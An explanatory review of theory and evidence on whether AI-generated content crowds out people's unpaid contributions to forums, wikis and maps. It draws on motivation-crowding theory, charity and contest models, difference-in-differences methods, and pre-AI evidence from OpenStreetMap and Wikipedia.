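# Does AI-generated content crowd out people's motivation to contribute? Theory, evidence and conditions

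## What crowding-out means here, and how it is measured

Many websites depend on unpaid work. People answer programming questions, post drawings, review hotels and edit encyclopaedia articles, partly because they like doing it and partly because others notice and benefit. Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, now produces large amounts of the same kinds of material. Crowding-out here means the possibility that people contribute less as a result.

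Suppose a volunteer spends her evenings answering strangers' questions on a forum, and the forum's owner installs an AI agent that replies to every question within minutes. She may answer fewer questions, since the asker already has an answer and few readers scroll down to a second one. But she may also answer more, because quick replies could bring in more people with more questions, or because she hopes to find clients on the forum and has to post more often to stay visible. Her response depends largely on why she was answering in the first place.

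### Why people contribute without pay

A contributor may enjoy the puzzle in a question or the feeling of being good at something. She may also want to help the person who asked, care about votes and thanks, or hope that a reader will one day pay her.

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, count only some of the motives in this list as intrinsic. They define intrinsic motivation as doing something for the satisfaction in the activity itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for an outcome separable from the activity. Enjoyment is intrinsic, and the feeling of competence is nearly so, since they treat it as a basic need that interesting activities satisfy. Pride is extrinsic, even when nobody else is watching, and so is work towards a goal that the person sincerely values. Their example is a boy who memorises spelling lists because he wants to write well. By the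 same reasoning, a volunteer who answers questions because she believes in helping people is extrinsically motivated, even though she acts willingly.

Researchers who study online communities rarely follow this usage. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 242 contributors to open-source software, uses a scheme with a middle category, "internalized-extrinsic", for outside rewards that people have made their own. *Who is Authoritative?* (2012), a study of users of the question-and-answer site Quora, uses only the intrinsic and extrinsic categories. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (Zhang, Zheng and Yan, 2026), a study of counsellors on a Chinese forum, defines intrinsic motivation most broadly.

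| Motive | Ryan and Deci | Gerosa and colleagues | *Who is Authoritative?* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic | not listed |
| Feeling competent | intrinsic | not listed | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| Wish to help | extrinsic, if it serves a valued goal | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| Recognition | extrinsic | internalized-extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |
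| Money or clients | extrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic |

The row for recognition matters most because a large volume of AI output seems most likely to reduce the attention contributors get from others. A claim that AI weakened "intrinsic motivation" on some platform could therefore mean that people enjoyed the work less, or only that they got fewer likes. The two can be connected, because votes and thanks are feedback that makes people feel competent. Ryan and Deci hold that such feedback raises intrinsic motivation in the strict sense, provided people also feel that they are acting by choice.

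People also contribute for several reasons at once. Among the open-source contributors, about 91% agreed that they took part for fun, 85% out of altruism, 93% to learn, 67% for their careers and 28% for pay. *The Phantom Steering Effect* found a similar overlap in a 2020 survey of 70 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of those users, 87.1% wanted to increase their own knowledge, 68.6% to contribute to the community, 50% to raise their reputation score and 24.2% to earn badges. Both samples are small and self-selected, but they suggest that contributors don't divide neatly into enthusiasts and careerists.

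### When a payment weakens a motive

The older theory of motivation crowding is about payment. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) traces it to two bodies of work that developed for years without reference to each other. One began with Richard Titmuss, who in 1970 compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with the mostly paid supply in the United States and argued that payment damages the values behind giving. According to *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013), he argued that paid blood would be of worse quality, cost more per unit and be morally inferior to a gift. The same paper says he did not predict a smaller supply of blood, although Frey and Jegen, like many others, take him to have predicted that fewer people would be willing to donate.

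The other source was a series of experiments that the psychologist Edward Deci published in 1971 (described in detail in Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico's *Beyond Reinforcement*, 2019). Deci had 24 people work on a puzzle of three-dimensional shapes over three sessions, and in the second he offered one group a dollar for each puzzle solved. During a break in the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room and secretly timed how long each person kept working on the puzzles, with magazines available as an alternative. The paid group spent much less time on the puzzles in the last break than in the first, while the unpaid group's time fell by less. In a second experiment, at a college newspaper, a team of four headline writers earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, this team hardly got any faster, while an unpaid team kept improving. In a third experiment,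 Deci gave praise instead of money, and the praised group stayed interested.

These samples were tiny, and the puzzle result was only marginally significant. Later laboratory evidence is stronger. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) pools 128 studies. On average, rewards for taking part in a task, finishing it or doing it well lowered people's later free-choice engagement by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, a modest to moderate amount, while positive feedback raised it.

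Frey and Jegen put the idea into economic terms. A person chooses a level of performance $P$ to maximise benefit minus cost, $B(P,E) - C(P,E)$, where $E$ is an outside intervention such as a payment. At the best level, one more unit of performance brings as much benefit as it costs. Working out how that level shifts when $E$ rises gives

$$\frac{dP^*}{dE} = \frac{B_{PE} - C_{PE}}{C_{PP} - B_{PP}}$$

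The denominator is positive because each additional unit of effort brings less benefit and has a higher cost, so the sign depends on the numerator. A payment raises performance by lowering the marginal cost of performing ($C_{PE} < 0$), since slacking now means losing money. If the payment also reduces the satisfaction people get from the work ($B_{PE} < 0$), that lowers performance, and performance falls overall when the lost satisfaction outweighs the lower cost. Frey and Jegen expect crowding-out where people see the payment as a means of control, and expect intrinsic motivation to grow where people see it as support.

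Not everyone accepted the evidence. A 1994 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce led to the verdict that the effect was largely a myth. Deci and two co-authors replied, as Frey and Jegen recount, that the critics had dropped nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers and had included dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose. Outside the laboratory the case is weaker. Niza and colleagues found seven randomised studies of incentives for blood donation, with 93,328 participants. In the five that they could pool, the odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63, so the data show no clear change in either direction. Later field evidence, which the labour-economics institute IZA summarises in *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*, has rewards raising donations.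 Nor did people who had been in trials that paid them to stop smoking or lose weight do worse than others once the money ended, according to the reviews discussed in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*

Economists and psychologists disagree partly about when to measure crowding-out. Economists measure how much people supply while a payment lasts, and psychologists measure what people do after it stops. Someone could easily do more while being paid and less afterward.

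### A rival supplier in place of a reward

Zhang and colleagues expect AI-generated content, meaning work produced mainly by a generative model, to leave each human reply less noticed and less used, so that people who answer in order to be noticed and useful will answer less. They call this response intrinsic crowding-out. Deci's explanation does not fit this case well. His paid participants came to feel that the money was controlling them, but the forum volunteer is offered no money and remains as free as before. If her motivation weakens, it is more likely because she feels less needed or less noticed.

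Frey and Jegen distinguish motivation crowding, which changes what a person wants, from the way government subsidies displace private gifts to charity, which leaves donors' preferences unchanged. The AI case looks closer to the charity case. A volunteer may care about helping as much as ever but have fewer chances to help. If so, her effort should recover once the agent is gone or the site finds a way to bring readers back to human answers. It may not recover if months of being ignored have made her enjoy the work itself less.

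### Other reasons to contribute less

Contributions can fall after AI arrives for reasons that can be mistaken for intrinsic crowding-out. The most common is probably diversion, in which people take their questions to a private AI tool and volunteers answer less because fewer questions are posted. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that regular answerers on Stack Overflow posted fewer answers after the release of ChatGPT, while askers accepted a larger share of them. A loss of recognition would not produce both changes.

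One check for diversion is to divide answers by questions. If a forum's questions fall from 100 to 70 a month and the volunteer's answers fall from 10 to 7, she still answers one in ten, and nothing suggests that she is less motivated. The check is rough because the questions people still ask there may be the hard ones. Diversion can also reduce motivation, since a volunteer has fewer people to thank her when fewer people ask questions. But the cause in that case is the loss of askers, and removing AI-generated content from the site would not bring them back.

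Some people withdraw because they object to AI companies training models on their work. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes creators putting up paywalls, blocking web crawlers and taking work down, and *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 2024 protests over Stack Overflow's partnership with OpenAI. The best measurement comes from *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024). In August 2020 the stock-photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 of its images for uses that included commercial AI training. Photographers with work in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Image generators had not yet reached the general public, so competition from AI images cannot have started the decline.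 The same photographers showed no such change on Instagram, so they had apparently turned against Unsplash rather than lost interest in photography.

Lost income is another possible reason people contribute less. A photographer who posts to attract buyers has less reason to post once the buyers turn to AI. Peukert and colleagues found stronger reactions among users with professional equipment, and a stronger effect after more capable image generators had become widely known, which suggests that money played some part on Unsplash too. Researchers separate income from other rewards by comparing people who earn something through their contributions with people who do not. Zhang and colleagues compare counsellors who, before the AI agent arrived, had answered in public but sold no sessions with counsellors who had sold sessions but never answered in public. This is a sensible proxy, but a counsellor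 with no sales may have been answering in the hope of a first client.

Finally, someone who has let a chatbot draft her answers may later find writing them herself tedious. This change comes from her own use of the tool, so it could happen even on a site with no AI-generated content. To detect it, a researcher needs to know who uses AI or assign its use in an experiment.

If AI-generated content crowds out intrinsic motivation, contributions should fall where that content appears, including among people with no income at stake, even though the supply of questions or readers has not fallen. If lost recognition is the reason, each contribution should also draw less notice than before. Few data sets allow researchers to check all of this at once.

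### Three measures of effort

Studies measure human effort in three ways: the number of contributions over some period, such as answers per week; effort per contribution, which most researchers can only approximate by length in words; and exit, when a person stops contributing altogether.

Exit can look like a change in effort per contribution. Suppose one volunteer writes answers of 200 words and another writes answers of 50, for an average of 125. If the second leaves, the average rises to 200, though nobody is trying any harder. Something similar happened on Unsplash, except that the average fell. New uploads from the affected photographers, taken together, became about 30% less novel, but Peukert and colleagues found no drop in novelty when they followed individual photographers over time, so most of the decline came from a change in who was still uploading.

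Length can also be measured only when someone has written something. The data of Zhang and colleagues cover 156,322 counsellor-weeks, but only 2,173 of them contain a reply in the part of the forum where the AI agent works, so their counts draw on far more data than their average lengths. Many studies also report likes and votes, which measure rewards and do not directly measure effort. Post counts have also become a less accurate measure of human work. Kim and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, answers from people who had mainly asked questions grew more similar to a GPT model's answers.

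### Difference-in-differences

Most of the field studies rely on a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose forum A installs an AI agent and forum B does not. Volunteers at A go from an average of 10 answers a month to 7. Volunteers at B go from 8 to 7. Looking at A alone, one would blame the agent for a loss of three answers. Looking only at the months afterwards, one would see 7 against 7 and conclude that the agent did nothing. Difference-in-differences subtracts B's change from A's:

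(7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −2

The method uses the one answer lost at B to estimate the effect of anything else that happened in those months, such as a holiday season or people everywhere taking questions to ChatGPT. It attributes the other two lost answers to the agent.

This works only if A would also have lost one answer without the agent. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe whether it holds, but researchers can check earlier data. If A and B moved together for many months before the agent arrived, the assumption is believable. If A was already losing two more answers than B in each earlier period of the same length, the estimate of −2 just reflects the continuation of that trend.

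The comparison group must also be unaffected by the AI. If B's volunteers wrote less because people had taken their questions to A for the quick replies, B would otherwise have held steady, and the true effect at A is −3. This problem arose on the Chinese counselling platform, where activity fell in one subforum after the platform put its AI agent in the neighbouring one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the platform's counsellors with those on a different platform, and with the same counsellors a year earlier.

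An estimate of −2 combines the effects of every cause of the change that is specific to A. To get closer to motives, researchers repeat the calculation separately for different groups, such as people with and without income at stake, or add the number of questions to the equation.

Sometimes no unaffected group exists. ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone on Stack Overflow on the same day, so Kim and colleagues used an interrupted time series. They fitted the trend of the year before the release, extended it forward and measured how far the following year's data departed from it. The extended trend serves as the comparison, as forum B did, but the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that began around the same date.

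## Why machine output could lower or raise human effort

A forum volunteer may answer fewer or more questions after an AI agent arrives, and Zhang and colleagues give verbal arguments for both outcomes. Economists worked out most of the underlying logic decades earlier in studies of charities and contests.

### Less notice for each post

Machine output could lower human effort because readers have limited time. If machines add posts and the audience stays the same size, each human post gets less attention, an effect called attention dilution. It then receives fewer likes, votes and thanks. This lowers the marginal social return, the recognition and sense of usefulness that an author gets from one more contribution, so some people who post for recognition stop.

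In an invented example, visitors to an art site give out 1,000 likes a week and people upload 500 drawings, so a drawing gets 2 likes on average. Then 500 machine-made images arrive, each half as attractive to visitors as a human drawing. They attract as many likes as 250 human drawings would, so the average for a human drawing drops to 1,000/750, or about 1.33 likes. If the audience later grows by 50% and gives out 1,500 likes, the average returns to 2.

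Suppose an artist cares only about likes and needs the equivalent of 1.5 likes to make up for the effort of making and posting a drawing. She posts when she expects 2 likes, stops when she expects 1.33, and starts again once the audience has grown. An artist who needs only 1 keeps posting throughout. So does an artist who needs 1.5 but gets pleasure worth half a like from the drawing itself, because 1.33 + 0.5 is more than 1.5. Recognition falls by a third for all three, but only the first artist, who was barely willing to post, changes her behaviour.

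Departures also limit further departures, because each one leaves more likes for the remaining drawings. Even if all 500 human drawings came from artists who need an average of 1.5 likes per drawing to keep posting, most would stay. The average returns to 1.5 once about 417 human drawings remain, a loss of roughly one in six. Audience growth of 12.5% would have prevented that loss.

The average loss of likes doesn't show how differently artists are affected. On most sites a few people get most of the likes. An artist who is used to fifty per drawing may not care about losing some, while a beginner who used to get one may now get none. The size of the effect also depends on how the site displays images. If readers can filter out machine images, there is hardly any dilution. If the site sorts by date, even machine images that nobody likes will push drawings off the front page, and the loss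 could be larger than in the example.

### When someone else has already helped

A volunteer who only wants people's programs to work has a different reason to stop answering, because once the AI agent has given a correct answer, a second one adds little, however many readers see it. Economists study this as a problem of providing public goods, which benefit everyone who cares about them regardless of who provides them.

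In the simplest model, a pure altruist cares how much help people in need receive, not who supplies it, so she gives less when others give more. The classic prediction is complete crowd-out, meaning that if the government taxes her a dollar and passes it to her favourite charity, she cuts her own gift by a dollar. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that, in this model, the fraction of people who give anything shrinks to zero as the economy grows. But real charities have many donors, and large forums have many people answering questions, so something besides pure altruism must keep people contributing.

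Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from their own giving, which a gift from somebody else cannot replace. With this motive added, crowd-out is incomplete. A formula that Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, use for charity can be adapted to the forum:

$$U = (1-a-b)\ln F + a \ln G + b \ln g$$

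Here $F$ is the free time the volunteer keeps, $g$ is the time she spends answering, and $G$ is all the help that askers get, her own included. The weight $a$ measures how much she cares that people get help, and $b$ how much she values being the one who gives it. Suppose she has ten hours a week to divide. Her best choice for $g$, in hours, depends on how much help the AI agent and other people already provide:

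| Help from others (hours' worth) | Pure altruist ($a=0.5$, $b=0$) | Mixed motives ($a=0.4$, $b=0.1$) | Pure warm glow ($a=0$, $b=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.9 | 5 |

All three volunteers behave identically until someone else starts to help. The pure altruist then withdraws completely, while the volunteer who values only the act of answering doesn't react. The volunteer with mixed motives cuts back quickly at first, then slowly, and never goes below about 1.7 hours.

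Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, explain why the decline slows. As total help grows, each extra unit matters less, so altruism gradually stops being a reason to contribute and only the warm glow remains. They found little crowd-out in American donations to 125 international relief organisations between 1986 and 1992, whether the other money came from the government or from private donors to similar organisations.

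Laboratory experiments find much more crowding out. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 economics students into groups of three and let each contribute up to seven tokens to a common fund. Some groups faced a "tax" that forced every member to contribute at least two. Including the tax, these students contributed only 0.57 tokens more than untaxed ones, offsetting 71.5% of it. Ottoni-Wilhelm and his co-authors paired each participant with a child whose house had burned and let the participant add to the money the experimenters were spending on books for the child. Crowd-out was 97% when the experimenters gave little and 82% when they gave a lot. They estimated that 9% of participants cared only about their own act of giving, and that the rest were split about equally between pure altruists and people with mixed motives.

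These results are compatible because they concern public goods of different sizes. Helping a single child who has one or two donors is a small public good, while a large relief organisation is a big one that no single gift will change much. A forum is a collection of small public goods, since each question comes from one person and needs perhaps one good answer. This suggests strong crowd-out within a thread. A volunteer who finds a question already answered can move to another thread, but if the agent answers everything, she can only work on the questions it answered badly.

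The charity results need adjusting for AI because a tax takes the donor's money, whereas an AI agent takes none of the volunteer's time. A single altruist should therefore cut back by less than an hour for each hour's worth of outside help, and in the table she cuts half an hour. A group of altruists comes closer to full replacement because each also responds to what the others do. Nine such volunteers would together cut 0.9 hours for each hour's worth of AI help.

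Warm glow does not always prevent withdrawal either. *A theory of impact philanthropy* (Duncan, 2004) describes a donor who wants to make a difference personally, and whose satisfaction can therefore fall when other people give. A volunteer with this motive may leave the forum just as the pure altruist does. The altruist is glad that the askers have their answers, but this volunteer loses the satisfaction of being needed.

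### Posting more to keep one's share

Some contributors care about their share of something, such as the clients who find a counsellor through a public forum. When rivals multiply, they may respond with competitive effort, meaning extra contribution to keep a share of visibility or clients. The standard model is the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each contestant's chance of winning a prize equals her share of everyone's total effort, as if she were buying lottery tickets. If the prize is worth $V$, a unit of effort costs $c$, and her rivals put in $E$, then effort $x$ brings her an expected gain of

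$$V\frac{x}{x+E} - cx$$

She should add effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative, $VE/(x+E)^2 - c$, to zero gives her best reply:

$$x^* = \sqrt{\frac{VE}{c}} - E$$

When this is negative, she does best to put in nothing. With $V = 100$ and $c = 1$:

| Rivals' effort | Her best effort | Her share | Her gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
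| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Modest competition from machine output raises the contributor's effort from 21 to 25, but a very large amount of it reduces her effort to zero. Her gain falls with each row of the table, even where her effort rises. So if contributors work harder after a platform installs an AI agent, the platform can't conclude that they are better off.

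In a two-player contest, a player's best reply to more effort from her rival is to raise her own effort if she is putting in more than the rival, and to lower it if she is putting in less. Klunover and Morgan (2018) state this rule in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* and credit it to Huseyin Yildirim. When this simple contest has many rivals, the comparison is with their combined effort. This severely limits the argument that competition from AI raises human effort. On a forum where a thousand counsellors compete for the same clients, nobody contributes more than all the others together, so the model predicts that each of them will respond to an AI agent by doing less. Greater effort makes sense only if the real contest is much smaller, for example between two specialists in the same disorder.

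Field evidence on human rivals supports the idea that effort rises and then falls as competition increases. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied online contests in which freelance designers submit logos for a prize of a few hundred dollars and the sponsor rates entries from one to five stars during the contest. Designers with a top rating and no strong competitor mostly made small changes to their top-rated design. A strong competitor pushed them to try new designs, but heavy competition led them to stop submitting. They were most likely to produce original work when they had about even odds against one rival of similar quality. The designers were competing for money, so the result applies more readily to a counsellor looking for clients than to a hobbyist.

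Whether people fade out or leave suddenly depends on how visibility responds to effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), a study of how to compute the outcomes of such contests, shows that effort declines smoothly to zero when returns to effort are constant or diminishing, but can drop abruptly when they are increasing. Suppose a contestant's chance depends on the square of her effort, perhaps because the site's ranking favours frequent posters. With the same prize and cost as before, she puts in about 50 when a single rival puts in just under 50, but quits if the rival goes slightly above 50. On such a site, a small increase in machine output could cause one of the seemingly most committed members to stop contributing.

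A contributor who isn't competing for a prize may also post more, to reach a target number of likes. Suppose an artist wants about 20 likes a week and stops posting once she has them. If the average falls from 2 likes per drawing to 1.33, she posts fifteen drawings instead of ten. One artist can make up her loss this way, but artists as a group can't. In the earlier example, human drawings got all 1,000 likes before the machine images arrived, and now the machine images get some of them. Artists can't get the full 1,000 back however much they post, and each extra drawing lowers the average for everyone else.

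### A larger audience

AI can also bring more people to the site. Someone who expects to wait two days for a reply may not bother to ask, but will if an agent replies in minutes. Some of the new askers will have problems the agent handles badly, or will want to hear from a person. This is demand expansion, a growth in the number of readers, askers or requests that gives people more occasions to contribute.

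Growth in demand or rewards can reverse most of the losses described so far. The artist with a cost of 1.5 likes returned when the audience grew by half. In the contest, the counsellor who quit when a rival's effort was 100 would return with an effort of about 22 if the prize rose from 100 to 150. A pure altruist would have new people to help. The artist who wants 20 likes a week is an exception. With a larger audience she would post less, because ten drawings would again be enough to reach her target. Researchers could use this to distinguish her from someone who competes for clients and would post more in a larger market.

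But the audience has to grow enough to match the added machine output. If the art site received 1,000 machine images instead of 500, it would need twice its original audience to keep human drawings at 2 likes. Some of the new requests also have to need human help. If a forum's questions double but the agent answers all the additional ones well, the altruist has no new work.

The audience may even shrink, as readers tire of sorting through more material or take their questions to a private AI tool. *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) presents a model in which information overload eventually lowers users' satisfaction. That result is close to an assumption because it follows directly from the formula chosen for satisfaction, so finding out whether the audience grows or shrinks requires data.

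### A model of people competing with AI

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, combine several of these forces by adding an AI to the Tullock contest. In the version with a single topic, creator $i$ produces an amount of content $x_i$, which counts both quantity and quality, and all human creators together produce $s$. Her payoff is

$$u_i = \mu s^{\gamma}\cdot\frac{x_i}{s + \alpha s^{\beta}} - c_i x_i^{\rho}$$

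The term $\mu s^{\gamma}$ is the number of visits to the topic. It grows with the amount of human content, but generally at a slowing rate, because $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The fraction is the creator's share of those visits. The AI's output, $\alpha s^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ also between 0 and 1, rises with human output because AI models learn from what people make. The last term is the effort her work takes, and with $\rho$ above 1 each additional piece is harder than the one before.

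Yao and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is at least as large as $\gamma$, meaning that the AI's output responds to human content at least as strongly as visits do, this contest has exactly one equilibrium, a state in which no creator could gain by changing only her own output. Creators can reach it by gradually adjusting their output. In equilibrium, creators with higher costs produce less and earn less, and when another human creator joins, the total output of the existing ones falls.

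Their most optimistic result is that on sites with very many visitors and creators, AI can change total human output only by a constant factor, which they interpret as a sign of symbiosis between people and AI. The constant depends on $\alpha$, the strength of the AI. At $\alpha = 10$, the lower bound on their scaled measure of human output is one twenty-second of the upper bound, so the theorem rules out the disappearance of human work on such a site but allows a large decline. In their simulations, total human output and the creators' total payoff both fall as the AI gets stronger.

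In another version of the model, each creator can let the AI do the work at no cost. With one topic and some further conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to AI and the others continue by hand. In simulations with 100 creators, more switched when the AI was stronger, and fewer when there were more visitors. The remaining human creators' average output rose as the AI improved, because the less efficient ones had left and competition among people had eased. A researcher who looked only at those who stayed would see effort rise and miss the fall in total human output.

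With several topics, the contest may never settle. Yao and colleagues give an example with two creators in which one adopts AI and the other reduces her effort. This leaves the AI with worse material to learn from, so the first goes back to working by hand. Adopting AI then becomes worthwhile for the second, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed. In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) study creators whose AI tools draw on one another's work. They find that dividing attention by Tullock's rule can leave no stable outcome, because each creator is tempted to do less and rely on the others.

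Several assumptions limit how well these results apply to volunteers. The creators in Yao and colleagues' model care only about visits and costs, so it leaves out enjoyment, warm glow and the wish to help. In the model, only human content attracts visitors, so AI can't expand demand. The AI also doesn't choose how much to post, whereas a company running an agent would.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI output depends on current human output. A model that has already learned from a forum keeps working after the volunteers leave, at least until its knowledge goes out of date. Even within the contest, this dependence gives people limited protection. With $\beta = 0.5$, halving human output cuts the AI's output by only 29%, so the AI's share of the content grows as people withdraw.

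### What each force predicts

Likes per post fall in half of the cases below, both among people who post more and among people who post less, so researchers can infer little about effort from a drop in likes. The number of posts is more informative when researchers can separate contributors by motive. They also have to account for the audience's size, because its growth can hide every other effect. The table gives the direction of each force with everything else unchanged.

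| Force | Type of contributor | Posts | Likes per post | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | Posts for recognition | Fall | Fall | Rises, starting with people barely willing to post |
| Attention dilution | Wants a fixed total of recognition | Rise | Fall | Rises if the total is out of reach |
| AI has already met the need | Wants people to get help, from anyone | Fall | No direct change | Rises where AI answers well |
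| AI has already met the need | Wants to make a difference personally | Fall | No direct change | Rises where AI answers well |
| AI has already met the need | Values the act of answering | Little change | No direct change | Little change |
| Competitive effort, modest rivalry | Seeks clients and leads a small field | Rise | Fall | Little change |
| Competitive effort, heavy rivalry | Seeks clients in a crowded field | Fall | Fall | Rises, suddenly if returns to effort are increasing |
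| Demand expansion | Most types, except those with a fixed target | Rise | Rise, unless posts grow faster than the audience | Falls |

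## Evidence from before generative AI: imported content, lost audiences and praise

Researchers had tested parts of the crowding-out argument well before generative AI. On OpenStreetMap and Wikipedia, outsiders did some of the volunteers' work. On Chinese Wikipedia, a government block cut off much of the audience, and on Stack Overflow, experimenters gave out praise. None of this involved a generative model, so the results don't depend on how people feel about machines.

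### A map that was already filled in

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers draw and correct. Volunteers in Germany started from an almost empty map, while those in the United States started from TIGER, a digital map that the Census Bureau keeps for its own work. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, the U.S. volunteers finished loading the 2005 edition of TIGER in 2007.

Because of an oversight, the import gave about 60% of US counties a complete census map and the rest a less complete one, according to *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* (Nagaraj, 2021). The timing of the import may have contributed to the difference. In *Fixing Tiger Deserts* (2014), posted on the site under the username dalek2point3, Nagaraj noted that the Census Bureau made major improvements to its data between 2000 and 2010, and that the import happened partway through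 them.

In an earlier abstract, Nagaraj calls the choice of counties quasi-random, and nobody had sorted them by how keen their mappers were. If Nagaraj is right, any later difference in volunteer work comes from the import.

Nagaraj analysed more than 350 million contributions by more than 577,000 people. Counties that started with the complete map later attracted fewer contributions and less activity from contributors than other counties, and in the long run their maps were of lower quality. *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2019), citing a 2017 draft of the study, reports that their error rate was about ten percent higher. However, densely populated urban areas benefited from the fuller import, and it did not discourage the more committed contributors.

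The simplest explanation is that volunteers had less left to do. This could explain why they contributed less to the fuller maps, but it doesn't easily explain why those maps became worse. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 roads and equally enthusiastic volunteers. If the import supplies 950 roads in one county and 600 in the other, volunteers can add 50 roads in the first and eight times as many in the second. But the volunteers with fewer roads to add should have had more time for corrections. The explanation works only if people mostly fix errors while they are drawing something nearby.

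Nagaraj's explanation is a lost sense of ownership. Mappers may feel responsible for updating a street or bridge they drew themselves, but not one imported from a government file. They called areas where nobody had touched the imported data "TIGER deserts".

Some mappers had a third theory, that the import made mapping less enjoyable. *Tracing Patterns of Growth and Maintenance in OpenStreetMap*, a set of talk slides, quotes Tobias Knerr, who wrote in 2015 that newcomers in Germany had the fun of exploring and filling in a blank map, while Americans faced the tedium of correcting repetitive errors. He added that not everyone accepted this theory. If it is true, the import reduced intrinsic motivation in Ryan and Deci's strict sense, because the work itself became duller.

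Nagaraj's early research notes, which he posted on OpenStreetMap in 2014, include a chart of the number of cycleways and similar paths, which rarely came from the census. The number jumped in the counties with missing data but not in the others. Both sets of counties presumably had plenty of cycle paths left to draw, so a shortage of work can't explain the difference. Perhaps people who started by drawing roads went on to draw other things. This is weak evidence, though, since a few energetic mappers could produce such a jump.

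The 2017 draft reached a more mixed conclusion, which Ramm (2017) shared with other mappers in *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"*. Imported information might encourage people to add very different kinds of knowledge, while discouraging "mundane and incremental" additions. The draft advised managers of new communities to hold back some of the information they already had, so that members could build something of their own.

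A mapper from Arizona objected on the OpenStreetMap mailing list (2018) that counties are a poor unit of comparison, since Maricopa County has 4.3 million people and neighbouring Yavapai County, which is nearly as large in area, has 228,000. Such differences would bias the result only if complete maps had gone more often to one kind of county, and a quasi-random choice across 3,093 counties should roughly even them out. The objection applies more strongly to the average effect, which hides the fact that dense areas reacted differently.

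The same mapper also argued that the import was worthwhile. One estimate quoted in the post was that volunteers, at the rate they were correcting the census data, would need another 31.7 years to touch every imported point. Without the import, much of the country might have stayed blank for a long time. Nagaraj's study does not contradict this, because every county in it received some imported data, and it compares fuller imports with thinner ones.

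### Two thousand characters on Wikipedia

Hinnosaar and her co-authors ran a randomized experiment on Wikipedia, using the articles on 60 medium-sized Spanish cities in the French, German, Italian and Dutch editions. For each city, they randomly chose two of the four languages and, in August 2014, added about 2,000 characters of text and some photos to the pages in those languages. Most of the material came from the Spanish and English editions. A single editor deleted all the Dutch additions within a day, which left 90 expanded pages and 90 unchanged ones in the other three languages.

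The additions were not trivial for pages whose median length a year later, excluding the added text, was about 6,600 characters. Hinnosaar and colleagues followed the pages for four years. They ignored edits by bots and vandals, and subtracted their own text from the length of the expanded pages. The table compares expanded pages with unchanged ones.

| Year after the addition | Difference in page length | Extra editors per month |
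|---|---|---|
| First | +7% | +0.12 |
| Second | +7% | +0.12 |
| Third | +7% | +0.01 |
| Fourth | +5% | +0.02 |

Only the increase in editors in the first two years is clearly distinguishable from chance. It was about one and a half people per page per year, on pages that initially had about four editors a year. Most of the extra editors were new to the page, and much of their work was touching up the inserted text. People who had edited the page before the experiment did not measurably change their behaviour, but there were few of them.

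By the fourth year, the 95% confidence interval for page length runs from 5.1% shorter to 14.1% longer. So the experiment rules out a large discouraging effect on these pages, though a small one remains possible.

The experiment by Hinnosaar and her colleagues also corrects a more hopeful estimate from 2016. Aaltonen and Seiler had found that longer Wikipedia pages attract more edits, and their simulation implied that this effect had nearly doubled the encyclopaedia's content. But a popular topic will have both a long page and many editors, even if neither causes the other. With random assignment, the initial effect was about two thirds as large as the earlier study implied, and there was no effect after that.

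### Why OpenStreetMap lost contributions and Wikipedia did not

The census import and the Wikipedia experiment probably differ most in how much content they added. The import covered a county's road network, which is most of what a new mapper would start with, while the experiment changed 30 pages in each language. An editor who found one city's page already improved could work on another city's page, but a mapper who knows one town well can't easily move to another.

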